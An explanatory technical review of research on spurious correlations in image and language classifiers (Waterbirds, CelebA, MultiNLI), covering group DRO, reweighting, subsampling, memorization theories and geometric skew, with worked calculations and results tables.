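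Two papers from 2026 tested whether stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, helps in other networks. *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) trained a small convolutional network on Waterbirds for 100 epochs at six strengths of weight decay between 0.0001 and 1.0. Worst-group accuracy stayed between about 7% and 9% at every strength. The network was much weaker than a ResNet-50, so the low figures are not comparable, but they give no sign that regularization helps unless something also makes the rare groups count for more. *STaR-DRO* (2026) trained a language model with three billion parameters, using a method that gives more weight to groups with high loss. Raising weight decay from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the validation loss in all nine groups. So a stronger penalty can help language models under this kind of training, even though it didn't help BERT on MultiNLI.

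### Adjusting for group size

Even with the strong penalty, accuracy under group DRO fell from training to testing by 15.4 points for waterbirds on land, compared with 1.0 point for landbirds on land. Worst-group test accuracy was 84.6%. If waterbirds on land were the worst group, their training accuracy was 100%, so the network had fitted all 56 of them.

Equal training losses therefore lead to unequal test losses, and a method that cares about test loss should aim for a lower training loss on small groups. Sagawa and colleagues did this by adding an estimate of each group's generalization gap to its training loss:

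$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{adj}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \max_{g}\; \left\{ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}$$

The constant *C* has to be tuned. Dividing by the square root of the group size follows the usual form of theoretical bounds on generalization, which shrink at this rate as the number of examples grows. The best value on Waterbirds was *C* = 2, which gives these adjustments:

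| Group | Training images | Adjustment at *C* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 0.267 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 0.147 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 0.062 |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.034 |

Waterbirds on land have a handicap of 0.233 relative to landbirds on land, so they count as the worse of the two groups until their training loss is at least that much lower. A loss of 0.233 on a single image corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of 79%.

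The adjustment raised worst-group test accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, cutting worst-group errors by more than a third, but average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. At *C* = 4 the adjustment was too strong, and small groups improved at the expense of large ones such as landbirds on land. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose only 1.1 points, from 86.7% to 87.8%, because the groups already had more similar generalization gaps under the strong penalty, leaving less to correct.

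The added term doesn't depend on the parameters, so it has no gradient of its own. It affects training only by changing which group has the highest total and therefore receives the most weight. In ERM it would only add a constant to the objective, which would change nothing. It also can't help group DRO once the training losses have vanished, because waterbirds on land would get more weight but their gradients would still be close to zero.

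The square-root rule is a rough approximation. For the ERM network, whose training errors were all zero, the test error on waterbirds on land was 1.9 times the error on landbirds on water, close to the 1.8 the rule predicts. But it was 100 times the error on landbirds on land, where the rule predicts about 8. The rule is meant for losses, not error rates, so an exact match isn't expected. Still, group size is probably not the only cause of the differences. In the two small groups, the background also points to the wrong answer, and the rule doesn't account for that.

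### Comparison with reweighting

A simpler way to give rare groups more weight is reweighting, which multiplies each example's loss by the inverse of its group's share of the data. Sagawa and colleagues implemented it by sampling from each group with equal probability, which has the same effect on average. Their group DRO algorithm also samples this way, and differs mainly in that it adjusts its group weights during training.

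The worst-group test accuracies in their main comparison of methods were as follows, with the binomial standard deviation in brackets:

| Dataset | ERM | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% (1.9) | 88.0% (1.3) | 91.4% (1.1) |
| CelebA | 47.8% (3.7) | 83.3% (2.8) | 88.9% (2.3) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% (1.6) | 64.8% (1.6) | 77.7% (1.4) |

On the two image datasets, reweighting achieved most of the improvement. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 3.4 points below group DRO's. That gap is about two standard errors if the measurements are treated as independent, and the gap on CelebA is about one and a half. Group DRO also benefited from the size adjustment, though the researchers limited this advantage by trying only one penalty strength per dataset. Reweighting had the higher average accuracy on Waterbirds, at 95.1% to 93.5%. The case for group DRO over reweighting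 is therefore modest for images. It is much stronger on MultiNLI, where reweighting did worse than ERM. Sagawa and colleagues think that equal weights overemphasized the rare group there, to the detriment of the others. Like group DRO, reweighting loses its effect in large networks that fit every training example.

Minimizing an average loss with the right fixed weights might work as well as group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues proved that such weights exist when the loss is convex and some technical conditions hold, because the group DRO solution then also minimizes a weighted average loss. But finding those weights requires solving the group DRO problem, so this saves no effort.

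When the loss isn't convex, suitable weights may not exist at all. The paper's counterexample has two data points and one parameter θ between 0 and 1. The best worst-case loss is 0.6, but any weighted average leads to a solution with a worst-case loss of 1.0. Losses like these would produce that result:

| Parameter value | Loss on point 1 | Loss on point 2 | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
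| $\theta_1$ | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| $\theta^*$ | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| $\theta_2$ | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Group DRO chooses the compromise θ\*, because its worst loss is 0.6 and the other two solutions each have a worst loss of 1.0. The weighted average loss at θ\* is 0.6 for any weights. One of the other two solutions always has an average of 0.5 or less, because at least half the weight falls on one of the points and one solution has no loss on that point. So minimizing a weighted average never selects θ\*. This couldn't happen with convex losses, because the parameter value halfway between $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ would have a loss of at most 0.5 on both points, which is lower than the loss at θ\*.

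The counterexample shows that reweighting can fail where group DRO succeeds, but two artificial data points can't show how often this happens in real networks. The 3.4-point difference on Waterbirds could have other causes, including the size adjustment.

Group DRO requires someone to choose and label the groups, and Sagawa and colleagues tested it with imperfectly chosen ones. On CelebA they replaced gender with a related attribute, whether the person wears lipstick, and added four attributes unrelated to the known correlation, such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups instead of four. Training with these groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 78.9% on the original four, compared with 86.7% when training with the correct groups and 37.8% with ERM. Lipstick is closely tied to gender in these photographs, so the test shows that group DRO can tolerate an approximate label and irrelevant ones.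 It doesn't show that group DRO works when the groups leave out the spurious feature, and Alloula and colleagues later found cases in which it didn't.

Group DRO also needs some training images that break the correlation. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reports that group DRO with a ResNet-50 reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.2% on Waterbirds, but only 27.6% when the training set contained no minority groups. A network trained only on landbirds on land and waterbirds on water can do well on every training group by relying on the background.

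### The 2026 reproducibility study

Waterbirds has an unusual construction, so the pattern of good fit and poor generalization needs to be checked on other datasets. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained networks on five other image datasets, including tissue slides from two hospitals and faces with an added watermark. For four of the datasets, they made two versions with different patterns of correlation, each with 800 training images, only 8 of them in each minority group. The fifth dataset, of ovarian follicles, kept its natural proportions. They trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, from random weights.

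In seven of the nine settings, worst-group training accuracy was 100%, while worst-group test accuracy was between 1.0% and 42.1%. The 2019 finding therefore doesn't depend on pasted backgrounds or on a pretrained network.

In the other two settings, the network failed to fit the rare groups even in training. In one version of the watermark dataset, worst-group accuracy was 12.5% in training and 7.3% in testing. On the follicles, the figures were 49.4% and 48.1%, so almost all the error was already present in training. Delzer and Bender kept the checkpoint with the highest overall validation accuracy, and the network may not have fitted the rare images until later. Poor worst-group test accuracy can thus result from failing to fit the rare groups or from fitting them without generalizing, and training accuracy for each group shows which happened.

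Delzer and Bender then applied group DRO to the trained networks instead of using it from the start. This is a hard test because in most settings the training losses were already close to zero. They used a strong weight decay, usually 0.1, and often needed several hundred epochs. The results varied widely. Worst-group accuracy rose from 9.2% to 53.9% in one version of the tissue dataset, but only from 38.2% to 39.4% in one version of a hair-colour task based on CelebA. In the watermark setting with poor training accuracy, it fell from 7.3% to 4.8%. Delzer and Bender had expected larger gains. They suggest that the initial losses were too small to change the network much and that eight images may not represent a group well.

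The results for last-layer retraining support the explanation based on small losses. The retraining used a balanced subset of the original training images, which the network already classified perfectly in most settings, and the improvement was usually small. The follicles were an exception, with initial accuracy on the balanced subset of only 81.6% and a rise in worst-group test accuracy from 48.1% to 70.8%. The follicle subset was also much larger, with 93 images per group instead of 8, so the higher initial loss may be only part of the reason.

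Individual results are unreliable because the validation sets had only two images per minority group, except for the follicles. In one watermark setting, group DRO reached 4.8% with correct group labels but 40.8% with labels from an automatic method that were often wrong for the minority groups. Better labels should not make a method worse, and Delzer and Bender attribute such reversals mainly to choosing models on so few images. The original networks' training and test accuracies are more reliable because the pattern recurs across seven settings and most of the test sets contain hundreds or thousands of images per group.

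## The 2020 explanation from memorization in large models

In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues proposed that a network fits its 56 training images of waterbirds on land by memorizing them, while it relies on the background for most other images. A model large enough to fit every training example can usually do so in many ways, and they argued that training favours the one that requires memorizing the fewest examples. A network that relies on the background has to memorize only the 5% of training images where the background doesn't match the bird, and the details it memorizes don't help it classify new images.

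### Experiments with model size

The 2019 experiments showed that reweighting and group DRO work best when something stops the network from fitting every image. Sagawa and colleagues then asked whether a smaller model would have the same effect as a stronger penalty. They used reweighting to train the models in their main comparison.

For Waterbirds, the researchers kept the image network fixed and varied the size of the classifier on top of it. They passed each image through a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, multiplied the network's output by a random matrix and set negative results to zero. They then fitted a logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, to the resulting numbers, called random features. They varied the number of random features from 1 to 10,000. For CelebA, they trained a 10-layer ResNet and varied its width, which sets the number of channels in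 each layer, from 1 to 96.

| Reweighted model | Worst-group error, training | Worst-group error, test |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds, models that fit every image | 0% | 42.4% at best |
| CelebA, width 1 | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA, networks that fit every image | 0% | above 60% |

Average test error fell as the models grew, but the lowest worst-group error came from models too small to fit all the training images. In models that fit them all, error was highest on the smallest groups, waterbirds on land and blond men.

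The small models learned patterns that work reasonably well in every group. A large model could use the same patterns and memorize only the images those patterns misclassify. Sagawa and colleagues wanted to explain why large models don't do this.

Under ERM, model size made little difference to worst-group error, which stayed near 44% on Waterbirds and above 50% on CelebA, while average error fell to 4.2% and 4.6% in large models. Large models therefore aren't worse than small ones in general. Reweighting lowers worst-group error in small models, but the benefit disappears as models grow, and large models end up with about the same worst-group error on Waterbirds as under ERM.

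A penalty on large weights restored much of the benefit of reweighting. With 10,000 random features, the reweighted model did best on the worst group when the penalty was strong enough to prevent a perfect fit, while standard training (ERM) did poorly at every penalty strength. On CelebA, however, a small network had the lowest worst-group error even under a strong penalty.

### A simulation with two noisy features

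Groups of photographs can differ in ways other than bird and background, so Sagawa and colleagues also made artificial data. Each of 3,000 training examples had a label *y* and a spurious attribute *a*, both either 1 or −1, which agreed in 90% of examples. The input consisted of 100 core numbers centred on *y* with a variance of 100, and 100 spurious numbers centred on *a* with a variance of 1. The ratio of the two variances is the *spurious-core information ratio*:

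$$r_{s:c} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{core}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2}$$

A ratio of 100 means that the spurious numbers predict *a* much more accurately than the core numbers predict *y*. Averaging the 100 core numbers gives an estimate of *y* with a standard deviation of 1, which has the wrong sign in 16% of examples. Averaging the spurious numbers gives an estimate of *a* that almost never has the wrong sign. A classifier that used only the core numbers would therefore have to memorize about 476 training examples, compared with 300 for one that used only the spurious numbers.

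The results resembled those on images. A small model had the lowest worst-group test error, 28.5%, while the error of large models levelled off at around 55%. Large models did very well on the majority groups and badly on the minority groups. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the spurious numbers with noise centred on zero, a large model had the lowest worst-group error, so the spurious feature had caused the large models' high worst-group error.

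They then varied the majority's share and the information ratio separately. With balanced groups, large models did better than all small ones on the worst group. The harm from size grew as either property increased, and small models did better only at information ratios of about 1 or more. Counting the examples to memorize would put the point where small models start to do better at a ratio of about 2, but exact agreement isn't expected because a classifier can combine the two features.

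### The cost of memorizing an example

To make the idea of memorization precise, Sagawa and colleagues analysed a simpler linear model. Each example has one core coordinate, one spurious coordinate and *N* noise coordinates:

$$x_{\text{core}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y, \sigma_{\text{core}}^2), \qquad x_{\text{spu}} \sim \mathcal{N}(a, \sigma_{\text{spu}}^2), \qquad x_{\text{noise}} \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0, \tfrac{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}{N} I_N\right)$$

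The noise coordinates represent details specific to one image, such as the exact arrangement of leaves behind a bird. When there are many such coordinates, the noise vectors of different examples are nearly perpendicular, so adding a multiple of one example's noise vector to the classifier's weights changes that example's score but barely affects the score of any other training or test example. In this model, memorizing an example means giving its noise vector a large weight.

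When *N* is much larger than the number of examples, a linear classifier can fit them all, and long training of logistic regression approaches the max-margin classifier. Up to scaling, this is the *minimum-norm separator*, the classifier with the smallest weights that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side:

$$\min_{w} \lVert w \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,(w \cdot x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } i$$

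Let $m_i$ be the score that example *i* gets from its core and spurious coordinates, counted as positive if it points to the correct label. If $m_i$ is below 1, the noise coordinates have to make up the shortfall. A weight of $(1-m_i)/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ on the example's noise vector does this and adds $(1-m_i)^2/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ to the squared norm. If the noise vectors are exactly perpendicular and equally long, the smallest possible total is

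$$\lVert w \rVert^2 = w_{\text{core}}^2 + w_{\text{spu}}^2 + \frac{1}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}\sum_i \max(0,\, 1 - m_i)^2$$

Suppose a classifier uses only the spurious feature, and this feature has no noise. With $w_{\text{spu}} = 1$, every majority example scores exactly 1 and adds nothing more to the squared norm of the weights. Every minority example scores −1, which is 2 below the required score, and adds $4/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$. The squared norm therefore grows with the number of minority examples.

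A classifier that uses only the core feature treats all groups alike, but the noise in this feature leaves a fixed share of all examples short of 1. Its cost grows with the size of the whole training set. Sagawa and colleagues proved both statements, with positive constants $\gamma_1$, $\gamma_2$ and $\gamma_3$:

$$\lVert w^{\text{use-spu}} \rVert^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2} \qquad\qquad \lVert w^{\text{use-core}} \rVert^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}$$

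The first bound holds for some classifier that uses the spurious feature, and the second holds for every classifier that does not use it. When minority examples are rare enough, the classifier that uses the spurious feature has the smaller norm.

The formula for the total norm also shows roughly how rare minority examples have to be. If the core feature has a standard deviation of 1, the best classifier based on it alone has a total norm of about $0.46\,n/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$. Ignoring the small contributions of $w_{\text{core}}^2$ and $w_{\text{spu}}^2$, using the spurious feature instead gives a smaller norm when minority examples make up less than about 12% of the data. In the simulation above they made up 10%.

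### Theorem 1 and its conditions

The minimum-norm separator may use both features at once, so comparing two extreme classifiers doesn't settle how well it does. Theorem 1 covers every possible mixture. It applies under these conditions:

- the majority groups make up at least $1 - \frac{1}{2001}$ of the training set, and there are at least 100 minority examples;
- $\sigma_{\text{core}}^2 \ge 1$, so the core feature is noisy;
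- $\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2 \le \frac{1}{16 \log(100\, n_{\text{maj}})}$, so the spurious feature is almost free of noise;
- $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2 \le n_{\text{maj}}/600^2$, which keeps memorization from being too cheap.

If *N* is large enough, the max-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least 2/3 with high probability, which is worse than random guessing.

The proof first constructs a classifier that uses the spurious feature and memorizes only the minority examples. The minimum-norm separator can't have a larger norm than this one, so it can memorize at most 0.5% of the majority examples. But a classifier that relied on the noisy core feature would have to memorize many more of them. Leaving out small correction terms, the proof relates the memorized share δ of the majority examples to the worst-group error:

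$$\Phi^{-1}(\delta) + \Phi^{-1}(\text{Err}_{\text{worst}}) \ge -\frac{2}{\sigma_{\text{core}}}$$

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With δ at 0.6%, which includes an allowance for sampling error, the first term is −2.51. The right-hand side is at least −2, so the second term must be at least 0.51. The error is therefore at least about 0.70, slightly above the 2/3 in the theorem.

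The theorem also covers a small model that has no noise coordinates and is trained with reweighting. After reweighting, the spurious attribute agrees with the label exactly half the time, so it carries no information about the label, and with unlimited data the classifier learns to ignore it. Sagawa and colleagues proved that the worst-group error is below 1/4 when $\sigma_{\text{core}}^2 = 1$ and the spurious feature has no noise.

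Waterbirds is far outside the theorem's conditions. A majority share of $1 - \frac{1}{2001}$ would allow only two exceptions in a training set of 4,795 images, and Waterbirds has 240. The theorem also requires 100 minority examples, which at that share means more than 200,000 training examples. The effect probably occurs under looser conditions, since the same pattern appeared in the simulation with 10% exceptions.

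The assumption that the core feature is noisy is a more serious restriction. A variance of at least 1 means the core feature alone gives the wrong label in at least 16% of examples. If the bird were enough to classify every image, a network using it would have nothing to memorize, so counting memorized examples would predict that the network uses the bird. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may not hold in practice, and later theoretical work studied a fully predictive core feature.

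### A rough count for Waterbirds

A network that relies on the background has to memorize the 184 landbirds on water and the 56 waterbirds on land. A network that relies on the bird has to memorize whatever share *e* of all 4,795 training images its bird feature gets wrong. The two numbers are equal when

$$e = \frac{184 + 56}{4{,}795} = 5.0\%$$

If the bird feature misfits 10% of the images, a model that uses it must memorize about 480 of them, so using the background requires less memorization. If it misfits 2%, the model must memorize 96, and using the bird requires less. If we add up squared shortfalls instead of counting images, and assume normally distributed noise in the bird feature, the point where the two require equal memorization moves to about 6%.

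The 2020 experiments don't measure *e*. A rough substitute is the 6.3% training-weighted average error of the size-adjusted group DRO network from 2019, which probably relies mostly on the bird. By this estimate, the two solutions require about the same amount of memorization, so the argument doesn't clearly predict which one a fully trained ResNet-50 will learn. The prediction is clearer for the random-features experiment, where the image network never learned to recognize birds for this task and even the best model had a worst-group error of 26.6%.

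This estimate is crude because *e* isn't fixed in advance. A network learns its features during training, and a bird feature it has barely begun to learn will misfit more images than a fully learned one. The two minority groups are also equally large and equally difficult in the theory, so it can't explain why the ERM network did worse on waterbirds on land than on landbirds on water.

### Reweighting and subsampling in theory

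The minimum-norm problem contains no example weights, which explains why reweighting stops working in large models. When a classifier gives an example a large score *s* on the correct side, the logistic loss is approximately $e^{-s}$. Multiplying the loss by a weight *c* is then the same as lowering the score:

$$c\,e^{-s} = e^{-(s - \ln c)}$$

In Waterbirds, reweighting gives each waterbird on land about 62 times the weight of a landbird on land. Since ln 62 is 4.1, training treats the waterbird's score as if it were 4.1 lower. This difference matters while scores are small, but without a penalty on large model weights, logistic regression on separable data keeps increasing its scores until the difference is negligible. Rosset and colleagues proved in 2004 that the solution approaches the max-margin classifier as the penalty goes to zero, and Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient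 descent without a penalty approaches it too. Reweighted training and ERM therefore end at the same classifier. Zhai and colleagues later showed a similar result for squared loss.

Showing the network each rare image more often doesn't help either. Every copy has the same noise vector, so once the network memorizes the image, it fits all the copies.

Subsampling removes images from the larger groups, which removes constraints from the minimum-norm problem. For Waterbirds, it leaves 56 images in each group, 224 in total. Half of these are exceptions to the background rule, so a network that relies on the background has to memorize 112 images. A network that relies on a bird feature that misfits 10% of images has to memorize only about 22. Relying on the bird now requires less memorization as long as the bird feature misfits fewer than 50% of images, up from 5% before subsampling.

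As predicted, larger models trained on subsampled data had lower average and worst-group errors on Waterbirds, CelebA and the simulated data. On CelebA, a large network trained on 3.4% of the images had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best small network, trained on all the images with reweighting, had a worst-group error of 25.6% and an average error of 11.3%. Later studies compared subsampling and reweighting in ordinary fine-tuning, and their results were less one-sided.

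Sagawa and colleagues saw a tension between using large models and using all the training data. Both lower the average error, but in their experiments a low worst-group error required giving up one of them. The tension depends on the training method, since their size-adjusted group DRO network from 2019 was large, used all the images, and still reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.5%.

### Model size under standard training

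Readers could easily take the 2020 paper as a warning against large networks. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) tested whether larger networks do worse on rare groups under plain ERM, which practitioners use when they don't know the groups. They varied the depth and width of several kinds of image network, and of BERT for MultiNLI, and trained each network until it fitted nearly all of its training data. They also compared pretrained networks with networks trained from random weights.

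Worst-group error did not clearly rise with size in any series of networks. On Waterbirds and MultiNLI, larger pretrained networks had lower worst-group error. A pretrained ResNet-152's error was about 18% lower than a ResNet-18's on Waterbirds, although it is unclear from the paper whether this means percentage points. Size had little effect on two CelebA tasks or in networks trained from random weights.

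These findings are consistent with the 2020 experiments, in which increasing model size hurt only under reweighting. When Pham and colleagues repeated the random-features experiment on Waterbirds with ERM, they also found a high worst-group error, which stayed near 50% beyond about 1,000 features. The improvement came from larger pretrained image networks, which can memorize more but have probably also learned better features from ImageNet. By the count above, a better bird feature misfits fewer images, so a model that relies on the bird has fewer images to memorize. The flat results for networks trained from random weights fit this explanation, but Pham and colleagues didn't vary size and feature quality separately.

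The size of the improvement is uncertain because the baseline was weak. In the paper's summary table, ERM has a worst-group accuracy of only 39.5% on Waterbirds, well below the 60% to 73% that other researchers report for fully trained networks.

### Memorization as a training signal

In the 2020 argument, the evidence for memorization is high training accuracy and low test accuracy on the same groups. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) estimates memorization for individual images. Its score is how much the probability a network gives to an image's correct label drops when that image is left out of the training set. A large drop means the network couldn't have learned to classify the image well from the other images alone. Retraining a network once for every image would take too long, so the paper uses an approximation called TRAK.

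In an ERM network trained on Waterbirds, images in the minority groups had higher scores than those in the majority groups. This supports the claim that the network memorizes the exceptions, but it doesn't show that memorization causes the network to rely on the background, because an image with few others like it would tend to score high under any explanation.

Bayat and colleagues also proved a theorem about a linear model with core, spurious and noise coordinates. ERM uses the core feature and classifies new examples correctly when there are no noise coordinates, but predicts the spurious attribute when there are enough of them. The majority share only has to exceed 50.1%, a much weaker condition than in the 2020 theorem, and the core feature can be almost free of noise. However, the spurious feature must be scaled up so that the model needs only a small weight on it. The model then relies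 on the background because it is easier to use, even if the bird misfits no more images than the background does.

Their training method, memorization-aware training (MAT), uses predictions on images that a network hasn't seen. An earlier method called XRM provides them by training two networks on random halves of the training set, so that each can classify the other's half. MAT corrects these predictions using the rates at which the networks confuse the classes, which gives a probability $\bar{p}$ for each label. It then trains a new network *f* with the loss

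$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(\text{softmax}(f(x_i) + \log \bar{p}(\cdot \mid x_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

where softmax converts scores into probabilities. Suppose the held-out prediction for an image on land is 90% landbird and 10% waterbird. If the new network gives both labels equal scores, its loss is 0.11 if the bird is a landbird and 2.30 if it is a waterbird. The prediction that the background makes easy is already supplied, so the new network gains little by learning it again. It gains most from learning whatever corrects the held-out mistakes.

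On Waterbirds, MAT reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.1% both with validation group labels and without any group labels, compared with 72.6% for the ERM baseline tuned with validation group labels. But a method that uses XRM's mistakes to guess the groups and then applies group DRO also scored 88.1%, so the improvement doesn't depend on this particular correction. Networks trained with MAT had lower memorization scores overall, and the scores were similar across majority and minority groups.

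The calculation for reweighting also applies to a fixed shift in the scores. Like a fixed weight, the shift should lose its influence in a linear model trained until its scores become very large. MAT stops training once worst-group validation accuracy no longer improves. This early stopping may partly explain why MAT works, and may also account for some of the drop in memorization scores.

Memorization doesn't always prevent a model from learning the right pattern. Bayat and colleagues showed this in a regression task with noisy targets by varying the strength of the noise coordinates in the input. When these coordinates were weak, the model learned the true function and used them only to fit the errors in the targets. When they were ten times stronger, the model learned the function only partially and memorized much of the rest. Both models fitted the training data almost perfectly, so training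 loss couldn't be used to distinguish them.

### Choosing images by difficulty

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, used scores related to memorization to choose a small training set. An ordinary difficulty score doesn't separate the bird from the background, so a common-looking bird counts as difficult if it appears against the wrong background. They therefore trained two networks. The first gives more weight to images it already classifies easily, which makes it focus on the background. The second uses a correction like MAT's to learn what the first one misses. Each image gets two scores, its average loss during training in each network. Earlier work had shown that accumulated loss bounds an image's memorization score.

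Images with a high background score are probably exceptions to the correlation. The method selects these first and then adds other images with a range of bird scores, until it has 10% of the training set, about 480 images. An ordinary network trained on this selection, with the classes balanced, gave the following results on Waterbirds:

| Training images | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| All images | 81.15% |
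| Random 10% | 62.15% |
| 10% with the lowest ordinary difficulty scores | 39.88% |
| 10% with the highest ordinary difficulty scores | 88.13% |
| 10% chosen by Fazla and Hashemi | 91.91% |
| Random 10%, balanced by group | 92.67% |

The five small training sets are the same size, yet their worst-group accuracy ranges from 40% to 93%. The mix of images therefore matters far more than their number, as one would expect from the argument for subsampling. The ordinary score, EL2N, measures how far a network's output is from the correct label. Selecting the most difficult images by this score works quite well on Waterbirds, presumably because many of those images are exceptions to the background rule.

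The separate bird scores had no visible benefit on Waterbirds, since a random selection balanced by group did at least as well. However, Fazla and Hashemi's method doesn't need group labels to find such a selection. On two of their three other datasets, it beat random balanced selection by an average of 9 and 12 points, although the balanced result on the second varied by about 14 points between runs. The fact that balanced selection works fits the 2020 theory but doesn't establish it, because removing the correlation between bird and background would also help if networks preferred the background for some other reason.

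## Why the background is used even when the bird would suffice, 2020 to 2023

The 2020 memorization argument assumes that the core feature is noisy. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, objected that classifiers also fail when the core feature perfectly determines the label, as the bird does in Waterbirds and the hair does in CelebA. Other explanations assume that the core feature is harder to learn than the spurious one, so they asked whether a classifier would still rely on an imperfect background feature if the bird were a perfect and simple one.

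### Five conditions for an easy task

They defined an easy task by five conditions, each of which rules out a different known cause of failure:

1. The core feature predicts the label perfectly, both in training and in testing.
2. The core feature has the same distribution in testing as in training. Otherwise a classifier could fail just because the test birds were harder to recognize, for instance half hidden.
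3. Within each class, the background doesn't depend on the particular bird.
4. In training, the background is a single number with two possible values, *B* and −*B*. Many weakly correlated details could otherwise add up to a nearly perfect predictor.
5. The core and spurious features occupy separate coordinates of the input, so the classifier doesn't have to disentangle them.

Waterbirds roughly meets the first three conditions but not the last two. Its backgrounds are varied photographs, and a network receives only pixels and has to separate out the bird itself. The easy task is therefore simpler than Waterbirds in ways that favour the classifier. If a classifier relies on the background even in the easy task, the cause must be more basic than noise or difficulty.

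### The four-point example

In the simplest task of this kind, one number represents the bird and equals the label *y*, which is 1 or −1. A second number, also 1 or −1, represents the background and matches the label in most examples. The four possible inputs correspond to the four groups in Waterbirds.

The max-margin classifier has the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. For the majority and minority groups respectively, this requires

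$$w_{\text{core}} + w_{\text{bg}} \ge 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad w_{\text{core}} - w_{\text{bg}} \ge 1$$

Adding the two inequalities shows that $w_{\text{core}}$ must be at least 1. The smallest solution is $w_{\text{core}} = 1$ and $w_{\text{bg}} = 0$, so the classifier does not use the background. The strength of the correlation does not change this solution, because a single waterbird on land imposes the same constraint as a thousand identical ones.

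This puzzled Nagarajan and colleagues, because the example seems to contain everything that matters about Waterbirds, yet the failure doesn't occur. Unlike real birds, though, the birds in the example are all equally easy to recognize.

### Geometric skew

Suppose instead that the core feature varies in strength, and that the hardest bird in the majority groups has a core value of 0.1 in the correct direction while the hardest in the minority groups has 0.5. This difference is likely if the minority groups are small, because a small sample contains fewer unusually difficult birds.

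A classifier that uses only the bird now needs a weight of 10 to give the hardest majority example a score of 1, so its squared norm is 100. A classifier that also uses the background has to satisfy

$$0.1\,w_{\text{core}} + w_{\text{bg}} \ge 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.5\,w_{\text{core}} - w_{\text{bg}} \ge 1$$

The smallest solution, $w_{\text{core}} = 3.33$ and $w_{\text{bg}} = 0.67$, has a squared norm of only 11.6. The background supplies most of the score for the hardest majority bird, and the minority birds are clear enough to overcome it. But this solution mislabels any new minority bird with a core value below 0.2, which a classifier based on the bird alone would label correctly.

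If the minority groups also contained a bird with a core value of 0.1, the background weight would drop to zero. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) uses a task of this kind, in which the core feature is always at least 0.1 from the boundary. With enough examples, the hardest bird in every group is about equally hard, and the classifier stops relying on the background.

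Real images have many core features, so Nagarajan and colleagues compared the norms of whole classifiers. Let $w_{\text{all}}$ be the smallest classifier that uses only core features and gives every training example a score of at least 1, and let $w_{\text{min}}$ be the smallest that does so for the minority groups alone. They call the difference between the two norms a *geometric skew*. Its effect can be worked out in three steps, with *B* equal to 1:

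1. Give the background a weight of 1. This contributes a score of 1 to every majority example and −1 to every minority example.
2. Use the core features to raise the minority examples from −1 to 1. This takes $2w_{\text{min}}$, which has a squared norm of $4\lVert w_{\text{min}}\rVert^2$.
3. Compare the total, $1 + 4\lVert w_{\text{min}}\rVert^2$, with the cost of using core features alone, $\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert^2$. If the norms are large, using the background is cheaper whenever $\lVert w_{\text{min}}\rVert$ is less than about half of $\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert$.

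The second step must not push any majority example to the wrong side. Nagarajan and colleagues found that adding this requirement barely changes the norm on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes).

The best classifier may lie between these two extremes. Leaving out small correction terms, their theorem bounds its background weight using the ratio of the norms, $r = \lVert w_{\text{min}}\rVert / \lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert$:

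$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{bg}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

As minority examples become rarer, *r* approaches 0 and the background weight must be at least about 1. At a weight of 1, switching the background lowers an example's score by 2, for example from 1 to −1. When *r* is close to 1, the upper bound forces the background weight towards zero. The bounds are loose between these extremes. In the worked example, where *r* is 0.2, they allow any weight from 0.11 to 4, and the actual weight is 0.67. Nagarajan and colleagues say they intend the bounds to show the effect of the skew, not to give tight numbers.

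### Testing geometric skew

The argument holds only if larger training sets need classifiers with larger norms. Nagarajan and colleagues observed this pattern but didn't derive it. They suspect it arises because larger samples contain rarer and harder examples.

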